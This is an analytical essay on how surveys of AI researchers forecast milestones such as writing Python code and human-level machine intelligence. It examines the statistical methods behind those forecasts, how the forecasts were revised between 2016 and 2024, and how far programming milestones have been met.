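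The fitting procedure distorts revisions between surveys. Suppose a milestone became feasible in 2021, everybody knows it, and the procedure puts the median three years after each survey. The forecast will be 2025 in the 2022 survey and 2026 in the 2023 survey. Researchers will seem to have become a year more pessimistic, although only the survey date has changed.

The obvious remedy is to ask respondents first whether the milestone is already feasible, and to ask for a date only if they say no. The organisers could then report the share who say yes, which would probably be more informative than the median date for a task like writing a sorting program.

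### When the answer is "never", or beyond the last question

Some people in the fixed-probabilities framing answer "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues replace these answers with 100,000,000 years. The exact number doesn't affect their results, because a curve with its median a million years away and one with its median 100 million years away both give a probability of about 0% for every year of interest.

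Averaging years instead of probabilities would change the forecast a great deal. In 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Eight people in a thousand writing "never" would be enough to produce such a mean.

Replacing "never" with 100,000,000 years has a less obvious flaw when someone writes "never" only once. A respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 100 years, but say the chance will never reach 90%. A gamma curve can match the first two answers, but a curve that does so reaches practically 100% long before 100,000,000 years. It therefore leaves no chance that the milestone never happens, although the respondent put that chance above 10%.

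Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, instead counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the calculation. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. All 15 gave one for machines that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, and 5 also gave one for machines that could do half of them.

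Leaving out the people who say "never" makes a forecast earlier. If 9% of a group think a milestone is impossible and the organisers average everyone's probabilities, the others have to reach 55% on average before the group reaches 50%. Including the 9% therefore usually makes the median date only a few years later. But the others would have to average 99% before the group reached 90%, which could easily take decades longer than reaching 90% themselves. Two surveys that treat "never" differently can therefore have similar median dates but very different dates for a 90% probability.

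The fixed-years framing can also produce dates far beyond the years people were asked about. In 2023, the questions about full automation of labour went up to 50 years ahead, and the median answers were 0% for 10 years, 2% for 20 and 10% for 50. For someone who gave those three answers, the best-fitting gamma curve has its median roughly 150 years away. That is three times as far away as the furthest year they were asked about, and the date depends mostly on the mathematical form of the curve. The forecast of 2116 for full automation of labour combines extrapolations like this with the answers of people who gave a date directly, so it deserves much less confidence than the forecasts for tasks that most people expect within 20 years.

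### Which choices matter most

Adamczewski's reanalysis is the most thorough attempt to work out how much each choice affects the result, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents it as an improvement on the organisation's earlier work. His four changes were to use the flexible curves, take the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, pool the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labour, and show how much individual respondents disagree.

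| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For full automation of labour, the published median is 2116 and Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

Pooling the questions explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski notes that for each question on its own, his method and the earlier one give very similar median years. Taking the median instead of the mean mostly changes the far end of the curve, because a minority of respondents expect full automation to take many centuries, and their answers lower the mean probability but not the median. The 80% date is therefore earlier in the pooled forecast than for either question separately. Pooling alone could not cause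 this, since a mixture of two curves always lies between them.

His median differs from the one Zhang and colleagues use because he takes the middle probability for each year and doesn't use the parameters. He believes, but has not proved, that taking the middle year for each probability gives the same answer. This is true for an odd number of respondents but can fail for an even number, because the middle two values have to be averaged. In the earlier example with two respondents, averaging their probabilities gives 5.2 years and averaging their years gives 11. With hundreds of respondents, the middle two values are almost identical, so this doesn't affect his results.

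Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which many forecasters like because it gives extreme predictions more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many respondents give exactly 0% or 100%. He could only make the method work by cutting off extreme answers at an arbitrary point.

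He found that, for this survey, the ordinary mean gives about the same result as taking the geometric mean after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%. This discards a lot of information, especially since half of the respondents had to give dates for exactly 10% and 90%.

He argues that the two questions should be pooled because people will quote one number whatever the organisers do, and they nearly always choose the earlier one. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation of labour, of which six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both. One other document, a white paper, quoted the forecasts for building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model. He also argues that AI Impacts can't object to pooling in principle, because it already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities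 answers.

The pooled date of 2073, which combines answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations, is hard to interpret. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings clearly describe the same event, but respondents may not have had the same event in mind when they thought about tasks and about occupations. If they didn't, 2073 isn't a forecast of any event. The date also depends on giving the two questions equal weight. More people answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski resamples the answers to balance them. Portfolio still reports separate dates for the 2024 round, 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. Comparing either date with the pooled 2073 would show a large revision that has nothing to do with AI.

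The change Adamczewski is most confident about is showing the range of the middle half of researchers' individual curves, which doesn't alter the forecast date. Earlier charts showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which only reflects how precisely a sample of this size measures the average. A casual reader could easily think that 95% of researchers fall inside that interval, but a band that included 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Even the middle half is very wide. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, it runs from a probability of 1% to 60%.

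Answers about the probability of full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and 100%, so an aggregate probability in between matches almost nobody's answer. Adamczewski recommends that short summaries quote the 20% and 80% dates and leave out the median. This is good advice for a single survey, but 80% dates are worse than medians for comparing survey rounds because they are much more sensitive to how the organisers combine the answers.

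### Other ways to collect forecasts

Better statistics can't make up for poor answers, and a respondent who spends a minute alone on a milestone may not know what machines can already do. The Delphi method addresses this by having experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and reasoning, and then revise their own answers, usually over several rounds. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used the method in late 2025 with 272 experts to assess the risks of AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the study's three rounds.

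For programming milestones, the exchange between participants would be most useful when someone has missed a recent result. A respondent who expects machines to need ten years to patch a security flaw might learn from another participant that a system did it last month. Anonymity makes it easier for participants to change their minds and limits the influence of famous names. Participants also don't have to agree. When the MIT panel's members named their top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

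The main argument against Delphi is that the answers are no longer independent, so people's mistakes are less likely to cancel out. If a persuasive but wrong argument circulates between rounds, it shifts everyone's answers, and so the average, in the same direction. A Delphi study would still help show why people revise their forecasts, because its rounds can be only weeks apart. If little happens in AI during those weeks, most of the change must come from the discussion.

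Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate by scoring them. A common rule is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

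Scoring forecasts on a yes-or-no question can be unfair to near misses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is very likely by 7 July, when it happens on 14 July. The forecast scores badly even though it was off by only a week. Scoring the whole distribution over dates avoids this problem, which is another reason to collect or fit complete curves.

Tournaments have the best evidence of accuracy, though it comes mostly from geopolitics. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the top performers in a series of tournaments, stayed accurate in later years, so their success wasn't just luck. Most of those questions had answers within about a year. Nobody can yet score a forecast that machines will take over the job of AI researcher in 2060, and it isn't clear that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

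The usual compromise is to ask about events in the nearer future. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* included a question about the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of that year, on a benchmark run by the testing organisation METR. The answers can be scored within months. Gruetzemacher and colleagues added four similar questions to an ordinary survey to check how good their respondents were at forecasting. These covered events that could plausibly happen within three years, such as the arrival of self-driving cars of a specified level.

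A platform such as Metaculus, which anybody can join, needs precise rules for deciding when an event has happened. Someone writing those rules for the Python milestone would have to settle questions it leaves open, such as whether the system may have seen quicksort in training. Participants choose which questions to answer, so a forecast may attract people who know the subject well or people who are unusually excited about it.

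Revisions are hard to study because the group of forecasters keeps changing. If a new coding system makes headlines and a thousand enthusiasts join the question that week, the median date can move even if none of the existing forecasters changes their mind. To rule this out, the platform would have to publish forecasts from the same forecasters over time.

An organiser could test all these methods fairly by randomly assigning researchers from the same pool to a one-off survey, a Delphi panel or a scored tournament. Each group would forecast the same programming milestones, chosen because they should resolve within two or three years. The same experiment could also compare the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings.

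## How the expected dates moved from 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers barely changed the date by which they expected machines to outdo people at every task. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 round and another five years earlier in the 2024 round. Changes in the dates for programming milestones are harder to track because far fewer people answered questions about each one. The expected date for automating the job of AI researcher moved about twenty years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is very unlikely to be chance. The date for writing simple Python code probably moved a year or two earlier, and the date for sorting long lists hardly moved.

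The AI Impacts rounds are fairly safe to compare in terms of their questions, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

### The programming milestones in 2023

The table shows the expected dates for the programming milestones in the 2023 survey and, for those AI Impacts had also asked about in 2022, how much shorter the expected wait had become. Grace and colleagues give exact dates for some milestones and only plot the others, so several entries are bounds inferred from their text and the order of milestones on their charts.

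| Milestone | Estimates in 2023 | Median date in 2023 | How much shorter the wait was than in 2022 (confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python for simple algorithms | About 250 | 2028 or earlier | 2.52 years (−0.65 to 5.69) | 0.077 |
| Building a payment website | About 250 | 2028 or earlier | New in 2023 | – |
| Fine-tuning a language model | About 250 | 2028 or earlier | New in 2023 | – |
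| Sorting long lists | About 250 | 2033 or earlier | 0.85 years (−2.06 to 3.75) | 0.56 |
| Patching a flaw | About 250 | 2033 or earlier | New in 2023 | – |
| Replicating a paper | About 250 | 2035 | New in 2023 | – |
| Doing and writing up a study | About 250 | 2042 | New in 2023 | – |
| The job of AI researcher | Up to 774 | Between 2050 and 2116 | 21.84 years (8.63 to 35.06) | 0.007 |

The table leaves out the two security milestones from the 2019 survey, which have no revision to report.

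In 2023, respondents gave simple Python code the earliest expected date of all 39 tasks. The payment website came 14th and fine-tuning a language model came 18th. Patching a security flaw came 33rd and was the last task they expected within ten years.

Sorting long lists came only 23rd. Respondents expected a machine to build a whole payment website first, although any programmer would find sorting much easier. They probably ranked it this low because the system has to learn the sorting procedure by itself, so a language model that writes a sorting program has arguably avoided the problem. Some respondents may also have suspected that nobody was working on the task any more, although the definition of feasibility meant they should ignore that.

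People who cite these surveys often say that the date for simple Python code was about 2027 in the 2022 round and about 2025 in the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues don't print either date, but their other results fit the claim. Python has an earlier date than the payment website, which had at least an even chance by 2028, so Python's date can't be later than 2028. One of their charts ranks the milestones by how far they moved between the two rounds. Among the tasks that respondents expected fairly soon, only writing a bestselling novel, translating a newly discovered language, and winning the Putnam mathematics competition moved further than Python.

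The claim is therefore plausible, though somebody presumably read the exact years off a chart. Anyone who needs more precise dates could calculate them from the anonymised answers, which Grace and colleagues have put online.

### Shorter waits and earlier dates

The claimed Python dates are a convenient example of the difference between years from now and calendar years. The year 2027 was five years away in 2022, and 2025 was two years away in 2023:

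$$\text{change in wait} = (2027 - 2022) - (2025 - 2023) = 5 - 2 = 3 \text{ years}$$

The calendar date moved by only two years, from 2027 to 2025. The third year is just the time that passed between the surveys.

For the tests in the table, Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers for each repeated milestone. They used Yuen's test, which discards a share of the highest and lowest answers in each group before comparing the averages, so that a few answers of "never" don't distort the result. They included only people in the fixed-probabilities framing and compared the number of years those people gave for a 50% chance.

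Grace and colleagues don't state whether the differences are in waits or calendar dates, but waits are much more likely. They describe the HLMI comparison as one of "predicted time until a 50% chance". Respondents in this framing gave a number of years, and when someone typed a calendar year such as 2033, the organisers subtracted the survey year.

The results support the same conclusion. The average answer fell for 27 of the 32 repeated tasks. If the tests measured calendar dates, the combined forecasts should also have moved earlier for about 27 tasks, but they did so for only 21. Subtracting one year from each difference raises that count to 23, which is closer. We wouldn't expect an exact match, because the combined forecasts also include the fixed-years answers and use a different kind of average.

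(The two rounds were about 15 months apart, but one year is the right correction. The organisers get their dates by adding the wait to the calendar year of the survey, so that 24 years from 2023 becomes 2047.)

With this correction, the tests suggest that the date for simple Python code moved about 1.5 years earlier, close to the two years in the common claim. The date for sorting long lists moved about two months later. That agrees with the chart of changes, where this task is near the bottom and must be among the 11 whose dates moved later. The date for the job of AI researcher moved almost 21 years earlier.

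### How strong the evidence is for each milestone

The published p-value for Python, 0.077, is the probability of seeing a difference of at least 2.52 years if people had really expected the same wait in both rounds. But if they had kept to the same date, the wait would have become a year shorter. Testing whether the date changed therefore means comparing the 2.52 years with one year rather than zero. A rough calculation from the published figures then gives a p-value of about 0.25.

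So the Python result on its own is weak evidence either way about whether researchers changed their minds. At most about 92 people saw the question in 2022, and only half of them saw it in the framing that the test covers. With so few people, the change would have to be about 3.6 years for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the wait in 2022 really was around five years, a change that large would mean a fall of more than two-thirds.

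The result for sorting long lists is even less informative, because its corrected confidence interval runs from about three years later to almost three years earlier.

The AI researcher result is much stronger. After the correction, the interval still runs from about 8 to 34 years earlier, so the expected date almost certainly moved earlier. The combined forecast also moved earlier, by an amount that Grace and colleagues rank between the 13 years for HLMI and the 48 years for full automation of labour. AI researcher is also the only one of the four named jobs that respondents to the 2023 survey expected to be automated sooner than respondents in 2016 had.

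It would be easy to conclude that researchers had learned something about automating their own work in particular. The other answers from the same part of the survey suggest a duller explanation for some of the change:

| Occupation question | How much shorter the wait was than in 2022 (confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years (−2.7 to 2.4) |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years (1.0 to 5.9) |
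| Surgeon | 5.9 years (0.3 to 11.6) |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years (8.6 to 35.1) |
| A job among the last to be automated | 31.7 years (4.5 to 59.0) |
| Full automation of labour | 37.5 years (13.1 to 62.0) |

The changes are largest for the milestones that respondents thought were furthest away. If respondents cut every expected wait by a third, a nine-year wait would shrink by three years and a sixty-year wait by twenty. A general belief that AI was progressing faster could therefore produce a large revision for AI researcher and a small one for retail salesperson, even if no one had a specific view about either job.

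Truck driving is an exception. Its wait didn't get shorter, probably because people were thinking about robotics and self-driving cars, where they may have seen less progress. The table also casts doubt on the paper's statement that all four named jobs had earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. If the wait for truck drivers stayed the same, the date moved about a year later. Truck driving also sits below several tasks in the ranking of changes whose dates must have moved later.

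### All of the repeated tasks

Individual tasks have small samples, but the 32 repeated tasks together give a clearer result. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of them moved earlier and the dates for the other 11 moved later. The average shift was 1.0 year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years across tasks.

Grace and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.18 years, which looks too small, since a standard deviation of 2.0 divided by the square root of 32 is about 0.35. The average is still almost three times the larger figure, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But some caution is reasonable because each person forecast four tasks, and an unusually optimistic group of respondents would shift many of the dates at once.

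Few of the individual changes are convincing. In the published tests, seven of the 32 tasks have a p-value below 0.05, and all seven have shorter waits. If we subtract a year for the passage of time, only three tasks clearly move to an earlier date: writing a bestselling novel, answering factual questions that have no settled answer, and transcribing speech in noisy conditions. Two clearly move to a later date, beating the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. With 32 tests, we would expect one or two such results by chance.

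The three tasks whose expected dates moved earlier all involve language, which makes sense after a year in which ChatGPT was released. Programming also involves producing text, so it isn't surprising that the date for Python moved earlier too. The date for sorting long lists, which involves learning a numerical procedure, stayed roughly the same.

Over the longer period from 2016, however, the expected dates seem to have moved later. Grace and colleagues report that of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 3 had moved earlier and 15 had moved later. They don't list the 18 tasks or explain why they compare only those when all 32 date from 2016, so we can't tell from this result how the dates for Python or sorting changed.

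The later dates also don't show that researchers had become more pessimistic about most tasks. Since a fitted median always falls after the survey date, the 2022 round was bound to give a later date for any task that the 2016 respondents had expected by 2020. Many of the 2016 tasks had dates within ten years, so this probably affected several of the 15. To find out whether researchers had become more pessimistic, we would have to exclude every task with a 2016 date before about 2023 and compare the dates for the rest.

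### The dates for doing everything

Forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour have larger samples and a longer record. Most people who say that researchers now expect AI sooner are referring to these forecasts.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | – |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Number of answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 | – |
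| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | – |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Number of answers | 97 | 202 | 774 | – |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, and the rest from Grace and colleagues. (The 2016 numbers of answers include some that the organisers later discarded, and the same paper also gives the 2016 date for full automation as 2136.)

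The expected date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 18 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. Counted from the year of each forecast, the wait was 45 years in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Six of the seven years in the first drop, from 45 to 38, are the time that passed between the two forecasts. A newspaper could have accurately reported in 2022 that researchers thought HLMI was seven years closer than they had in 2016, although the date they expected had hardly changed.

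The change between 2022 and 2023 is the best-supported revision in the series. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the wait fell by 12.5 years, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4 and a p-value of 0.0001. Subtracting the year that passed in between makes little difference to this result.

Between 2016 and 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. For full automation of labour, the 50% date moved 22 years earlier and the 10% date one year later. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and most of those years had passed without it by 2023. So although the 50% date moved earlier, researchers didn't think a very early arrival was any more likely than they had in 2016.

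Forecasts for full automation of labour have changed more erratically. The median date shifted later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years in 2023. The 2016 forecast is based on fewer than 100 answers and the 2022 forecast on about 200.

Samples that small can easily produce a change as large as the first one. The second change is better supported, with a p-value of 0.005.

The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the average task moved only one year earlier over the same period. This is partly because most tasks were already expected too soon to move that far. A task that is eight years away can't move 13 years earlier. Researchers also don't seem to build their long-range forecasts from their forecasts for narrow tasks, so one can change much more than the other.

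In the 2024 round, the HLMI date moved another five years earlier and the date for full automation another 18. Portfolio doesn't mention a significance test, but the 2023 and 2024 rounds recruited from the same six venues and both had much larger samples than the 2022 round, so the five-year change in the HLMI date is probably more than noise. Portfolio gives no 2024 dates for individual tasks or for the job of AI researcher, so this section's record of the programming milestones stops at 2023.

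### Whether individuals changed their minds

The 49 members of the 2019 panel, who had also given forecasts in 2016, moved their dates for HLMI later. According to Zhang and colleagues, their median date went from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019, so their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57 even though three years had passed. The fresh sample of researchers in 2019 gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 for everyone in 2016 by the same method, so the expected wait stayed at just over 40 years.

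Zhang and colleagues tested these changes by randomisation. They shuffled the labels "2016" and "2019" among the answers many times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by as much as the real ones. They measured the difference both by the overall distance between the two forecast curves and by the largest gap in probability at any one date. Neither the panel nor the fresh sample differed significantly from 2016.

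The panel had 49 people, so its fourteen-year change could be noise. Alternatively, people who had been in the field since 2016 may have become more sceptical, while newcomers who gave earlier dates offset that change and kept the average forecast for the whole field stable.

The fresh sample gave about the same date as the 2016 respondents despite an easier definition of human-level AI, which may have been because researchers had become more pessimistic. The panel provides slight evidence for this, since its date moved later under the 2016 definition, but its sample was small.

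The panel is too small to show how researchers in general changed their forecasts for programming. Each member was asked about only four tasks, so about six of the 49 would have seen the Python question in 2016, perhaps three in each framing.

The fresh sample is more informative about narrow tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that many milestones had earlier forecast dates in 2019 than in 2016. The largest change was for writing a *New York Times* bestseller, which moved from 2059 to 2034, and they suggest that new transformer-based language models may be the reason. The dates for assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song also moved earlier.

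These dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey used a stricter standard, requiring a milestone to be achieved and made public. That standard should have pushed dates later, which makes the changes more impressive.

The shorter periods in the 2019 survey's fixed-years framing could explain its earlier date. The cleanest comparison would use only the fixed-probabilities answers, because those respondents didn't see a list of years. An earlier date in 2019 among those answers would be good evidence that beliefs had changed.

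The shorter periods might also help explain why the two surveys seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues reported that the expected dates for many tasks moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, but 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared had later dates in the subsequent AI Impacts rounds than in 2016. It seems more likely that much of the disagreement comes from the different questions and calculations than from researchers becoming more optimistic by 2019 and then more pessimistic by 2022.

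### Whether the 2023 sample was different

The largest revisions came in the year AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six, so the new respondents may have caused them.

Suppose researchers at the original two conferences, about 58% of the sample, still expected HLMI in 2060, and the combined date is roughly a weighted average of the two groups' dates. The newcomers would then have to expect HLMI in about 2029 to bring the combined date down to 2047. For Python, if the original group still expected 2027, a combined date of 2025 would require the newcomers' date to be about 2022, before the survey took place. Combined medians aren't exactly weighted averages, but the approximation is good enough to show that the expansion can't explain most of either change.

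Grace and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and found that their dates differed by about 0.4 years for Python, 0.1 for sorting long lists, 0.4 for AI researcher and 0.2 for HLMI. The dates differed by more than a year for only three of the 38 repeated milestones: full automation of labour (6.3 years), playing all Atari games (4.5) and telephone banking (1.3).

These differences are suspiciously small. Forecasts for the job of AI researcher vary so much that two randomly chosen groups of this size would probably differ by a few years. A five-month difference on one milestone could be luck, but the differences on most of the others are just as small. The comparison may not measure exactly what its heading describes, so the weighted-average argument is the safer reason to rule out the expansion as a major cause.

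The regional makeup of the sample may also have changed. In 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and had a known region. Their share in 2016 was about 25%, judging by the backgrounds of those who did and didn't reply when Zhang and colleagues wrote to them again. An increase of 14 percentage points would move the combined date about a year and a half earlier, which is worth correcting for but is a small part of the total change of 14 years.

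The field's rapid growth might affect the forecasts if newcomers expect different dates from experienced researchers. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between HLMI dates and either time in the field or number of citations. However, they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years.

The 2022 survey also had a higher dropout rate than the 2023 survey (27% compared with 5%). If those who dropped out in 2022 were the least interested in advanced AI, the remaining forecasts would probably have been too early, and the true change between the rounds would be larger than the published one.

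The answers to other questions also suggest that the two samples had a similar outlook. In both years, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that AI doing research would lead to an explosion in technological progress. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was also 5% in both years, although the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Dates moved a lot while most of these opinions stayed the same, as we would expect if similar people had changed their minds about timing. If the 2023 survey had instead attracted many more people who were excited or worried about AI, we would expect their other opinions to differ too.

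The evidence that researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023 is therefore good for HLMI and for the job of AI researcher, but still indirect. AI Impacts could test whether they did by surveying its earlier respondents again, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019. With 2,778 respondents in 2023, even a 24% response rate would give a panel of more than 600 people. If each received the same four tasks as before, about 70 would forecast the Python milestone a second time.

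## How past forecasts compare with what machines did

Machines could write short Python programs by 2021, about five years before the typical respondent in 2016 expected it. The 2016 forecasts were more accurate in total. Researchers expected other tasks far too soon, and by early 2023 machines had managed about as many of the 32 tasks as the forecasts implied. In 2023, researchers moved their 2022 forecast for the Python milestone slightly earlier, but machines had arguably met it before either forecast was made.

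### From learned sorting to whole projects

*Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates program synthesis, which produces code, from program induction, in which a neural network learns to carry out a procedure but never writes it down. The best-known neural systems at the time of the 2016 survey, such as the Neural Turing Machine, did induction, which is all the milestone on sorting long lists requires. Synthesis systems at the time wrote tiny programs, such as the short text-editing programs that Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill feature works out from a few examples.

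A program synthesis system needs a statement of what the program should do. The lecture slides in Stanford's *Code Generation* (2023) list four kinds: a logical formula, an equivalent program (perhaps a slower one), examples of inputs and outputs, and a description in ordinary language. Classical work relied on formulas and examples. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) argues that a complete solution would also have to understand English instructions, and recommends designing neural networks specially for writing programs. The point about English held up well, but the recommendation didn't, because the breakthrough came from general language models that developers trained on large amounts of code.

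OpenAI's Codex was the first of these models to attract wide attention, in July 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers trained it on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers, and ran its programs against tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one correct program for 70.2% of them.

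In February 2022, four months before the next AI Impacts round, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which wrote programs to solve problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li et al., 2022) reports an average ranking in the top 54.3% of human participants, which is about the middle. The system generated a very large number of candidate programs and submitted only a few that passed the example tests. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, seven months before the 2023 round, and OpenAI reported that it solved 67% of the Codex problems with one attempt at each.

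All of these problems were short and self-contained. SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023 while the survey was in the field, was much closer to a programmer's ordinary work. Each problem gives a model the code of a real project and a real report of a bug or missing feature, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model solved 1.96% of the problems, so respondents who expected machines to patch security flaws within ten years were predicting abilities well beyond those machines had that month.

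By 2026 the best scores were close to 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human developers had checked. The comparison with 1.96% on the original set isn't exact, because that set was larger and messier. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rates the benchmark as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

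The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that writes correct code without knowing what the faulty tests expect should fail at least some of these problems, so a score near 100% probably reflects some memorised answers as well as skill. Still, memorisation on this scale can't explain most of a rise from 2%.

METR measures progress by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length, the model's 50% time horizon, is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase between those models. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version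 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long.

The largest projects now go well beyond that range. In 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer ported 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. A port is unusually easy to check, though, because the new version should do what the existing program does.

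That difference matters a lot when interpreting such results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of software tasks that would take a person years, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For tasks of the same kind, it predicts a 90% success rate only on those that would take a person hours or days. A programmer whose client has a vague idea of what they want has no existing program to copy and no test that shows whether the work is finished.

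### Where the programming milestones stand

The table gives a judgement on each milestone as of October 2026. The dates are from the 2023 round, which left out the two security milestones from 2019.

| Milestone | Median date in 2023 | Status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting long lists | 2033 or earlier | Disputed | How much of the method the system must learn by itself |
| Python for simple algorithms | 2028 or earlier | Met in 2021 | Whether the system may train on public code |
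| Finding a vulnerability | – | Met by 2025 | How much a person may help |
| Winning a hacking competition | – | No known win | Whether a suitable human team still exists |
| Patching a flaw | 2033 or earlier | Met by 2025 | Whether a system built for the purpose counts |
| Building a payment website | 2028 or earlier | Disputed, probably feasible | What makes the site secure enough |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 2028 or earlier | Met | How large the improvement must be |
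| Replicating a paper | 2035 | Disputed | Whether the system may use the original code |
| Doing and writing up a study | 2042 | Not convincingly met | Whether occasional success is enough |
| The job of AI researcher | Between 2050 and 2116 | Unmet | – |

The people who have graded the 2016 forecasts disagree about whether the Python milestone has been met. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, counts it as met. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought that language models shouldn't count, because Codex had seen quicksort in its training data. Levermore replies that the words "given only" in the milestone refer to the task's input, not the training. He points to the StarCraft milestone, where the machine is given a video of the screen and nobody takes that to rule out other training.

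Levermore's reading seems right, and the hand-written problems support it. A model that solves more than a quarter of unfamiliar problems at the first attempt is doing more than reproducing textbook answers. The milestone also only had to be feasible, not achieved. OpenAI built Codex on GPT-3, a language model it had announced in May 2020, so the milestone may well have been feasible in 2020, a year before anybody saw the result.

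**Sorting long lists.** Levermore counts this milestone as met because of an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ method. Stein-Perlman eventually deferred to him. But the machine learned roughly where each number belongs in the sorted list, and people designed the rest of the procedure. The milestone requires a system to learn "without being given the form of the solution", so a strict judge could reasonably say it hasn't been met. Although this is the most trivial programming task in the survey, it is among the hardest to judge because the field stopped working on the problem in the form the question describes.

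**Finding a vulnerability.** In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported using OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. The model found the flaw by reading code that Heelan had selected. He ran the model many times and confirmed that its report was correct. This meets the milestone, which only requires the machine to do most of the finding.

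**Winning a hacking competition.** An autonomous system called Mayhem played in the DEF CON final in August 2016 and came last. No autonomous system is known to have beaten the best human team there under the milestone's conditions. Strong teams now use AI tools, so the absence of a win is weak evidence about what machines can do.

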